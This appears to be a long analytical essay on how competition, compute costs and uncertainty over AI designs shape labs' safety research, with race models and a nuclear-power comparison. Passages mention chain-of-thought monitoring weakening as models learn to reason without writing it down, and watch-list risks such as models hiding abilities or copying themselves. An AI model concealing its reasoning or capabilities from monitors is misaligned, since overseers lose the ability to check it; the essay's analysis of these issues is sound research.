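| 2 | × 0.71 | 86.4% |

In the last row, the developer uses twice as much computing for safety as before but is still more likely to cause a disaster, because its performance has also grown. A larger safety budget therefore does not prove that a lab has become safer.

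The results differ if only one developer gets cheaper computing. A small discount can reduce safety, but a very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes the prize is fixed. A developer that also gained from performance itself might keep pursuing it.

Discounting computing for the less careful developer can do more for safety than discounting it for the more careful one, as it did in many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried. In this comparison, the more careful developer is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. If it gets the discount, its rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to offset the added risk.

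The model doesn't include hedging or uncertainty about designs, since the developers know all the relevant facts and choose once. Applying it to hedging requires an assumption about how hedging affects the price of computing. When θ is high, the model implies that labs become less safe if their large advance orders make computing cheaper for all of them, but safer if their many bets make computing scarcer and more expensive without yet improving performance. The claim that extra bets harm safety by using up computing therefore doesn't follow from the model without further assumptions.

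### When safety work pays for itself

The usual reply to worries about competition for computing is that safe products are also better products. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative θ. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. When θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier, so cheaper computing always helps.

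They also cite a 2022 study of language models by Bai and colleagues, which found that helpful and harmless models improved similarly as they grew larger. If safety and performance also grow at the same rate with computing, α equals β, and cheaper computing improves safety as long as θ is below 1. But Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ for real AI systems, so we cannot determine from their model whether cheaper computing would improve safety at actual labs.

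Their equations also leave out the most direct kind of spillover, in which safety work itself makes a model more useful. Suppose 10 units of computing would earn a lab 15 if it spent them on capability research. If the same computing would earn 9 when spent on safety, because customers trust the product more, the safety work costs the lab 6 in lost earnings. That cost falls to zero only if the safety work also earns 15.

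Monitoring might offset some of the computing it uses by preventing halts. If it uses 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors, ten weeks of monitoring uses as much as a two-week halt to that work would leave idle, so preventing one such halt every ten weeks would fully offset it. OpenAI found other uses for its computing during the July pause, so monitoring there would have to prevent halts more often to offset its computing use through these savings alone.

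Spillovers can also create more safety work. If θ is positive, each gain in capability makes the next model harder to keep safe. A lab that relies on sales to fund its safety work may then have no money for the parts that customers don't notice.

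## The case that hedging decides which risks are studied

Hedging could change what a lab's safety budget is spent on without changing its size. A lab that doesn't know which design will win has a reason to prefer safety work that stays useful if the design changes. It has little reason to study dangers specific to a design it considers unlikely, even if those dangers would be the worst ones for everyone else.

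### An example with three designs

Suppose a lab thinks design A has a 60 percent chance of winning, B 30 percent and C 10 percent, and it has enough researchers for only one safety study. A portable study would be worth 7 to the lab under any design. A study of A's dangers would be worth 10 to the lab if A wins, and a study of C's dangers would be worth 30 if C wins. Because C could do great harm to people outside the lab, the study of C would be worth 100 to society as a whole if C wins.

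| Study | Value to the lab if A wins | If B wins | If C wins | Average for the lab | Average for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Specific to A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Specific to C | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3 | 10 |

The lab chooses the portable study. If it had been certain of A, it would have studied A instead, so uncertainty has changed the subject of the research but not its cost. The study of C ranks last for the lab, although it ranks first for society, because C is unlikely and the lab would receive only 30 of the 100. The lab would study C first if it were certain of C, even though outsiders gained more, or if it counted the whole 100, even though C is unlikely.

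A bigger budget might not get C studied either. If each study costs 4, the lab gains by funding the portable study and the study of A, but it loses 1 on the study of C however much money it has.

The example assumes that a study of the wrong design is worth nothing, that the lab must choose before it knows which design will win, and that society values the portable study and the study of A as much as the lab does. The last assumption matters most, because if the portable study were worth 12 to society, the lab and society would agree on which study to do first. The lab's ranking also depends on the odds it gives each design. It would study C first if it gave C more than about a 23 percent chance of winning.

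If real labs behave like this one, they should do a lot of safety work that applies across designs, a fair amount on the design they sell today, and very little on dangers specific to designs they consider unlikely to succeed.

### What the labs say they are working on

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described a "portfolio approach" that hedged against uncertainty about how hard safety would be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as training on human ratings were already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe was plausible but a large research effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody could make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and raise the alarm. Anthropic aimed most of its research at the intermediate scenario, where it expected to make the most difference. It hedged little over which AI design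 would succeed, since it expected progress to keep coming from larger models and more computing power.

A portfolio of safety methods protects a lab only if the methods don't all fail together. If three methods each have a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is less than 1 percent when their failures are independent, but 20 percent when one shared weakness causes every failure. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, argues that a shared weakness is likely. Most monitoring and training methods need a person who can recognise bad behaviour when somebody points it out, and they may all fail once models are too advanced for people to do this.

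Google DeepMind considered that a new AI design might emerge but decided to plan mainly for the present one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the lab's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that can match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues thought such AI might arrive by 2030, so they wanted safeguards they could add quickly to existing systems. They assumed that the current paradigm would remain the main route to more capable AI. They saw no competing approach with similar promise, and they doubted that anyone could plan without some idea of how AI would be built.

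Their paradigm, however, covers any approach that relies on large amounts of computing and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. Diffusion models and world models would both qualify, so the plan depends less on language models than it first appears.

The plan also puts off some dangers for the reason the example suggests. One is goal drift, in which a model that keeps learning while people use it ends up with different goals. Shah and colleagues judged that this would take much more powerful learning during use than models then had, and perhaps a new architecture, so they left it for later, along with superintelligence and AI that edits its own weights. They expected enough warning to prepare safeguards because AI had not usually improved in sudden jumps. If continual learning succeeds, goal drift will be a real case of the neglected study of C.

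They left out two more groups of risks for reasons unrelated to design. They think ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, already work well against honest mistakes by an AI system. Harms from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems often require new laws or institutions, which one developer cannot provide.

By July 2026 the same team had moved its work closer to Google's products. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain that the team used to avoid studying the current problems of Gemini, Google's main model, because these seemed a poor guide to future dangers. The team now thinks today's models are probably similar enough to those that will speed up AI research that the lessons will carry over. Its interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, had concentrated on the sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to break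 a model's internal activity into separate concepts. The tool mostly disappointed in practical uses, and the researchers moved most of their effort elsewhere.

The team has nevertheless done some work on other designs. It devised a measure of how much reasoning an architecture can do without writing it down, and applied its ideas to DiffusionGemma, a model that generates text by diffusion. Google had already made a small bet on diffusion by building Gemini Diffusion, so its capability hedge may have given the safety researchers both a reason to study that design and a model to work with. Of everything in the labs' published plans, this example fits the claim most closely. It is also encouraging, because the researchers studied a less likely design without waiting for it to become dominant.

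OpenAI has concentrated its safety work more. At the end of 2025, Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, listed a public alignment agenda for Google DeepMind but none for OpenAI. The closest OpenAI has come to publishing one since then is an essay by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. He calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI avoids grading this text in training so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

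Monitoring a model's chain of thought would lose much of its value if a new design reasoned without words, and Pachocki reports that the method is already weakening with current models. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. They are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. OpenAI is trying to combine the method with monitors that read a model's internal activity. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* describes a team that mostly studies the chain of thought but cares about any way of auditing a model. OpenAI therefore has a fallback, but developed it for models much like its current ones.

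Anthropic now sorts its plans by type of protection. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security, safeguards against misuse, alignment, and policy as priorities. In May 2026 the company also published a research agenda for a separate institute, promising to study AI's effects on the economy, threats to society and how to withstand them, AI systems in everyday use, and the use of AI to do AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Neither list is organised around rival AI designs, but much of the institute's work should carry over from one design to another. A study of how automation affects wages, for example, would stay useful whether the AI was a language model or something else.

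### Dangers inside and outside the frameworks

The if-then safety frameworks show which dangers the labs consider serious enough for formal rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It put five more dangers on a watch list, including models that hide their abilities, models that copy themselves onto other computers, and help with nuclear weapons. It dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had covered, and left that risk to its ordinary usage rules.

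Under OpenAI's published tests, a danger is added to the main list only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either sudden or impossible to repair. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of these tests concerns design, so a slow harm across millions of users, such as a gradual loss of skills, would fail at least one of them even if OpenAI were certain that its current design would cause it.

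Google's framework covers a longer list of risks, including mass-casualty weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. According to Shah and Farquhar, Google was the first company to add a section on misalignment, meaning AI that knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. It later added harmful manipulation, and then a lower tier with lighter rules for less severe risks. Anthropic's policy likewise concentrates on weapons and the automation of AI research.

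Lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots, and a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines fall largely outside these lists. A lab may still work on such problems outside its framework, as Anthropic's institute does on the economy, but the framework would not oblige the lab to hold back a model because of the findings.

### What labs publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to measure labs' priorities by counting papers. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted them by approach, and judged whether each approach would also make the companies' products more useful.

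| Approach | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, and some of it quickly |
| Understanding models' inner workings | 19 | Indirectly |
| Reliability in unusual situations | 10 | Yes, for high-stakes uses |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Possibly |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes |
| Preventing AI from seeking power | 3 | It could make them less useful |
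| Alternatives to deep learning | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Not much |
| Building small misaligned models to study | 1 | Less than other work |
| Safety when AI systems interact | 0 | Yes, as agents spread |

They also found no papers on control, which aims to keep a misaligned model from doing harm. Every model the three labs sell is built with deep learning, which trains large networks of simple connected units. Only 2 of the 80 papers were about finding a safer alternative to deep learning, as we would expect from the three-design example.

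These counts are out of date. Google DeepMind has since published a roadmap for control and built monitors for the agents its own staff use, so an approach with no papers in 2024 became a priority within two years. Paper counts are also an unreliable measure of effort. Shah and Farquhar write that the team hasn't published most of its work on safeguards or its recent experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. Labs have good reason to keep some safeguards work private, because publishing a defence can help attackers.

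In a larger survey, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI research from five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 as research on safety and reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas of actual use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted 9 company papers on medical uses, 6 on manipulative or flattering behaviour, and none on addiction.

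Universities did little better, at 6 percent. They don't sell chatbots, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. However, outside researchers often lack the data they need to study a product in use. Safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent).

More recent surveys have covered more institutions. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents for seven leading model families, along with papers from major AI conferences between 2022 and 2025. The companies consistently addressed discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and factual errors. They gave far less attention to addiction and to deskilling, in which people lose abilities they stop practising because AI does the work. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety and 10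 concerned mental health or human thinking. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. It relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it could have missed papers that used other terms.

Such totals also depend on where researchers look. *Whose Safety?* (2026) gathered 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 76.5 percent of them from machine learning conferences and 2.5 percent from conferences on ethics and society. An unweighted count of that collection would mainly reflect what machine learning researchers regard as safety.

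None of these surveys records how likely a lab thought each design was, so none can show that hedging caused the gaps. Some of the gaps also don't fit the claim, because addiction, deskilling and bad medical advice are dangers of chatbots that people already use. A lab can study these dangers without a forecast about rival designs, so uncertainty about design is no reason to neglect them.

### The pull of work that also sells

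Spillovers come mostly from safety work on the design a lab is selling now. In the example, if A is already on the market and studying it would add 5 to this year's sales whichever design eventually wins, the study's average value to the lab rises from 6 to 11. It is then worth more to the lab than the portable study. Spillovers can therefore remove a lab's reason to hedge its safety research.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) worried about a related problem, that researchers might improve a safety score merely by making the model more capable. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything it has seen. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this. By their standard, a new method counts as progress on safety only if it detects more anomalies than the classifier's accuracy alone would predict. They recommended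 that safety researchers also report effects on general ability, and preferably choose work that affects it little.

They did not claim that labs prefer work with spillovers. Delaney and colleagues came closer, predicting that companies would favour feedback methods with near-term benefits over speculative ones such as debate. Their paper counts only partly support this. The most useful approach had the most papers, and several of the least useful had very few. But honesty research, which would also improve products, had 3 papers, and research on safety among interacting AI systems had none. Google DeepMind's later work on debate is also evidence against the prediction.

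Labs now speak openly about the overlap. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only after OpenAI had built models that reason in words. He also writes that the company chose not to give mathematics research extra attention because it sees automating AI research, including alignment research, as more urgent. OpenAI has also advertised for AI oversight researchers who "see safety and usefulness as coupled goals".

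Hendrycks and Mazeika would distrust such a close connection, but Anthropic defended it in 2023. Anthropic argued that its researchers could not have developed their later methods without training on human ratings, and that safety work that visibly improves products might persuade other companies to invest more. It added that useful methods "do not have to be" profitable, since some would help only with more advanced models. Both sides can be right about different work. The overlap between safety and product work gives a lab a good reason to do more safety research in total, but it also steers that research towards problems customers notice.

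Some current work has almost no spillover. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that isolating the company's training and test environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also moved safety and alignment projects into the new environments ahead of other work. A lab guided only by sales would have struggled to justify either choice, unless it expected another breach to cost more.

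### What happened in nuclear power

Civil nuclear power offers a longer record of what researchers study once one design dominates. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan explained how the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the chain reaction, came to dominate. The US Navy chose it for submarines in the 1950s, so its makers had a head start when power companies began to buy reactors. Government support and growing experience then widened the lead. Cowan doubted the light-water reactor was the best design available, and thought gas-cooled reactors might have done better with the same backing.

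Each type of nuclear reactor has its own accident risks. Most light-water reactors keep their cooling water under high pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the water can flash into steam and escape, and the fuel may melt from the heat it still gives off after the chain reaction stops. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium runs at low pressure and can't lose its coolant that way, but sodium burns in air. American researchers devoted much of their effort to pipe breaks. They built a small light-water reactor in Idaho to study them, and from 1978 they deliberately let its coolant escape, but they learned little about the risks of sodium from these tests.

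The government kept working on the alternatives, however. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission put the fast breeder, a sodium-cooled design that it expected to come next, ahead of safety research on the reactors that power companies were buying. Work on sodium-cooled reactors continued, and in 1986 researchers disabled the automatic shutdown on an experimental one and cut the power to its cooling pumps. The reactor powered down without damage.

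So American safety research did narrow towards the winning design, although the government diverted money to the next design, which it was betting on. The more damaging narrowing happened within light-water research. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began when a valve stuck open and let coolant leak out slowly, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission on the accident faulted regulators for concentrating on large breaks and neglecting smaller, slower failures. Four years before the accident, a government study had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large ones.

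Licensing rules partly explain the neglect, since companies had to show that their reactors could survive the large break. After the accident, regulators and researchers paid more attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes. Uncertainty about reactor design had little to do with either change. An AI lab could make the same error if it tested its current models thoroughly for the few dangers in its framework but didn't study a less dramatic failure.

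The comparison is loose in two ways. Governments paid for much of the reactor research, so the gap between what a company gains and what society gains mattered less than it does for an AI lab. Reactors also run for decades, so it was worth studying the winning design in detail long after it was chosen, whereas labs replace their models within months.

### Other explanations for the same gaps

Law, customers, incidents and ease of measurement could all produce a similar mix of research. Chalkidis and Søgaard include law and commercial incentives among the possible reasons for the neglect of addiction and deskilling, but say their list relies heavily on their own perception. The explanations lead to different predictions in some cases, so they can be roughly tested.

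Law is a good explanation for some changes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists four dangers for companies to assess: mass-casualty weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework two months later. But it had added misalignment before the code was final, so law cannot explain every addition. Law also doesn't explain why company research on bias declined, as Strauss and colleagues found, even though discrimination is illegal in many settings where people use AI.

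In the same survey, the companies' research also reflects what customers want. Universities published more than twice as many papers as companies overall and nearly six times as many on medical uses. But the counts were almost even on hallucinations and other errors of fact or code, which annoy paying users every day, with 28 papers from universities and 24 from companies. Labs have less commercial reason to study addictive features, since making a chatbot less absorbing might reduce sales.

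Incidents can quickly redirect a lab's work. OpenAI reports that the Hugging Face breach, together with early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, according to a quotation on the blog thezvi. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had changed its mind about which design would win. The shift is therefore evidence that incidents, rather than hedging, drove OpenAI's decisions, at least that summer.

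Ease of measurement probably best explains which risks labs study. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can be measured. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's change of direction, the speaker describes work built around tasks that researchers can test on today's models. Shah and Farquhar admit that projects to evaluate alignment are usually "either important or tractable, but not both". A filter can catch a request for a weapon in a single message, but detecting dependence means following a person through many conversations, perhaps for months. That difficulty would explain why slow harms from existing chatbots are neglected. Uncertainty about design cannot explain it, because these chatbots already exist.

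Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the companies' focus to a philosophy inside the labs that stresses unlikely but catastrophic dangers from the model itself. That would explain why labs study power-seeking and loss of control, even though these risks are hard to measure and few customers ask about them.

Hedging is most convincing as an explanation of why labs have openly put off studying some dangers, such as goal drift, and why there is so little work on alternatives to deep learning. Even in these cases, a lab might avoid the work because nobody has a system to test. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart if a lab built a prototype that kept learning during use but still expected the design to fail. If its safety team then studied goal drift, the lack of a system had been the obstacle. If the team still ignored it, the design's low chance of success would be the more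 likely reason.

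## Whether competition removes the value of waiting

Much of the reasoning about hedging assumes that a lab can wait for test results, a winning design or better safeguards. Waiting is valuable only if the opportunity is still there afterwards. A lab that holds a model back for a year may lose its customers to a rival, and if AI becomes as powerful as some people expect, it may lose much more.

### What a rival does to the option to wait

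In the earlier example, a project cost 100 and returned either 180 or 60. Investing at once was worth 20 on average, and waiting a year for news was worth 40. If a rival has a 50 percent chance of taking the whole market during that year, the value of waiting falls to 20, the same as investing at once. If the chance is any higher, the lab should invest now. Greater uncertainty about returns makes waiting more valuable. If the project returns either 200 or 40, investing at once is still worth 20, but waiting is worth 50 without a rival, so the lab should wait unless the chance of losing the market exceeds 60 percent.

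Preemption means acting early so that a rival can't act first. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985 for firms adopting a new technology. Suppose a product will bring 120 to the firm that launches first and nothing to the other, while the cost of launching falls steadily from 140 to 60 over four years. Ignoring interest, a firm with no rival would wait all four years and gain 60. With a rival, each firm would rather launch just before the other, even at a slightly higher cost. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date until the end of the first year, so the launch happens then, when the cost is 120 and the winner gains nothing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes the general result that competition makes the launch earlier until leading is worth no more than following.

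Fear of a rival doesn't always outweigh the value of waiting, though. Huisman and Kort (2003) and Weeds (2002) combined preemption with real options, and Weeds found that enough volatility and technological risk can lead both firms to delay investing. Tan repeats Weeds's comparison of these firms to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint until the course ahead is clear.

In this older work, a firm can lose no more than the money it invested. Tan asks what changes when a failed launch could also cause a catastrophe that harms every competitor.

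### A race with a shared catastrophe

Tan's model has two players racing to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. Tan mainly has countries in mind, but the reasoning applies to labs too. The one that launches first is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of safe AGI, S the share of it that goes to the follower, I the cost of launching, and D the harm that each player suffers in a catastrophe. The chance that the system is safe is π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The players' expected payoffs are:

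Leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected harm, (1 − π) × D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × π), and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on this threshold.

Competition does affect whether the launch is worth making. The table gives three thresholds for a launch that costs 10, has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and leaves the follower with nothing.

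| Harm to each player (D) | Value at which leading beats following | Value at which the leader breaks even | Value at which the two players together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

If D is 100 and AGI is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 14. It launches anyway, because it would expect to lose 20 as the follower. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds, here from 12.5 to 37.5, the "suicide region". The region widens as D grows, because a larger catastrophe makes launching a worse idea but doesn't change the point at which the players launch.

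The last column counts harm to both players, so it shows when a launch would serve their joint interest. It leaves out everyone else, so a threshold for the whole world would be even higher.

Tan proposes two ways to raise the first threshold. The first makes the leader pay an extra penalty if its system fails. Because the follower doesn't pay it, the penalty doesn't cancel out. A penalty of 2D, or 200 in the example, raises the racing threshold to 62.5, the point at which the players together break even. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller penalty would still help.

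In practice, the penalty could be smaller than the one in the formula, where the leader pays only if the system fails, which happens 20 percent of the time. Tan wants the leader to put up money in advance and forfeit it for launching without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. If forfeiture were certain for such a launch, the leader would need to put up only 40 for the same effect.

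The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to share part of its gains. In the example, giving the follower 40 percent also raises the threshold to 62.5. An equal split would remove any reason to race, since the leader would pay the cost of launching and get no more than the follower. It would also remove the reason to launch even a perfectly safe system, unless the players shared the cost. Tan accepts some excess delay as a margin for error, because the gains can still be recovered after a late launch but not after extinction.

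### Whether the harm really cancels

The harm cancels because Tan compares leading with following, and a player can follow only if someone else launches. Both players could also wait. If that outcome is worth 0, it is better for both than losing 14 or 20.

A lab's choice therefore depends on the probability, q, that its rival will launch if the lab holds back. In the example, holding back has an expected harm of q × 20 and launching loses 14, so the lab should launch only if q is above 70 percent. If D is 1,000, launching loses 194 and a rival's launch would cause an expected harm of 200, so q must exceed 97 percent. The harm cancels only when the lab is certain that its rival will launch at once. If the lab has any doubt about that, a larger catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait.

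Waiting can also help when the rival is sure to launch eventually. Suppose the rival would use another year to raise the chance of safety from 80 to 90 percent. With D at 100, the lab would then expect to lose 10 as the follower instead of 20. It would expect to lose 14 as the leader, so it should let the rival go first.

Tan's extension shows the same effect in reverse. When a lab believes its system is safer than its rival's, the harm no longer cancels, because the lab thinks a catastrophe is less likely if it wins. If it puts its own chance of safety at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, leading is better by 16 instead of 6. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the labs most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. Two labs can each believe they are the safer one, in which case both hurry.

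Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't strike first expects to survive. That is the only difference between the two cases. With the numbers above, it would make the threshold for a first strike 37.5 rather than 12.5, and the threshold would rise as the harm grew.

The racing threshold also depends on the assumption that the follower gets nothing. That may be true of AGI, but it doesn't fit the models that labs sold in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had large businesses. If the follower keeps 30 percent, the threshold in the example rises from 12.5 to about 31. Some of the harm from an ordinary release also falls mainly on the lab responsible, as when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Such losses work like Tan's penalty and do not cancel.

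### When a shared danger sustains restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result with a simpler model. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

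The table uses A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25 percent.

| Rival's choice | Own choice | Own payoff if c is 10 | Own payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | Normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| Normal pace | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| Accelerate | Normal pace | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, even though each would get 60 if both kept to the normal pace and only 50 if both accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, a country does worse by accelerating if its rival keeps to the normal pace. In general, restraint is stable if the shared cost c is greater than (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 20 here.

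If the rival accelerates, however, accelerating is better by 20 at either cost, because the shared harm cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. The two models therefore agree about this case, even though their conclusions differ. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas a player already in a race should assume its rival will accelerate. Whether rivals behave that way can't be settled mathematically.

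Even at a cost of 30, mutual acceleration remains stable, so a large danger makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each side will hold back only if it has good reason to believe the other will too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly describes the race between states as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

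Countries can sustain restraint even when the danger is smaller if they choose again each round and can punish cheating. In one version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, once either country accelerates, both do so for good. Suppose c is only 10, and in each round before AGI arrives a country gets 5 if both hold back, 4 if both accelerate, and 7 if it alone accelerates. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, holding back is worth about 14 more than cheating. If the chance is 50 percent, cheating is slightly better, because there may be no later rounds to punish it in. A restraint agreement would therefore be hardest to keep when AGI seemed close.

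Rivals can also respond to each other while a race is under way. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop for good, and the danger comes from pushing the frontier further. If one firm stops and the other sees it at once, the second firm no longer has to keep up and may prefer to stop too. In every equilibrium, the firms stop at or before the point where the danger of another step outweighs the profit from getting ahead of a rival that has stopped.

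This ceiling depends on the danger. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, it is about 3.5 units of development time, and doubling the danger at every stage lowers it to about 1.7. Rivalry still harmfully prolongs development, since the firms would stop after about 1.0 units if progress didn't affect how they split the market.

The result depends on trust and on how quickly each firm can detect that its rival has stopped. If detection is too slow, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. When each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a reckless type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because a firm may prefer to see its rival stop before stopping itself.

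A later model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, as a fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can develop the technology, and danger arises only when the technology gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

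- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because each would rather race even if the other did too.
- Between that level and (1 − g) × α, both racing and a safe pace can last.
- Above (1 − g) × α, permanent racing breaks down, because a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival does not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half the top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90 percent of the top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up less growth. But the firms in the model cannot choose g, so the model doesn't show whether they would pay for that research.

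### What racing does to safety effort

The harm still matters when a lab decides how much to spend on safety before launch, even where it cancels from the decision to launch. In Tan's formula with no share for the follower, each extra percentage point in the chance of safety is worth 1 percent of V + D to the leader. With V at 20 and D at 100, raising that chance from 80 to 85 percent is worth 6 to a lab that expects to launch first. With D at 1,000, it is worth 51. So a lab in a race it can't stop still has a reason to invest in safety, and a bigger catastrophe strengthens that reason, as long as the work doesn't make it lose the lead.

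Safety work often slows a lab down. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. Suppose a team's speed is its ability minus its safety effort. A team with an ability of 10 can put almost 3 into safety and still beat a rival with an ability of 7 that puts in nothing. If the rival's ability is 9.5, the team must keep its safety effort below 0.5 to win. A close race therefore reduces the safety effort a leader can make without losing its lead, even if it cares about safety as much as before.

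*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied the side that is losing. In each round, two players chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Whoever had moved further by the end won 100. The race lasted nine rounds on average, but the players didn't know when it would end. The experiment found that falling behind drove players to unsafe development. It did not test Tan's cancellation, because the risk of a setback applied only to a player who won or tied, not to both.

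*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race among several labs. Each lab divides its computing among customers, safety and capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all of them. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. A lab counts the harm to itself but not to its rivals. With three labs, each therefore still counts the danger that its own speed creates, but at only a third of its full size.

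| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with no advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three, set to maximise their joint profits | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research. Gan then calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The figures are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. Making speed worthless in the contest cuts the risk to 12 percent. If the contest remains but each lab counts all the danger from its own research, the risk falls only to 33 percent. On these assumptions,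 sharing the prize would reduce the risk more than liability would.

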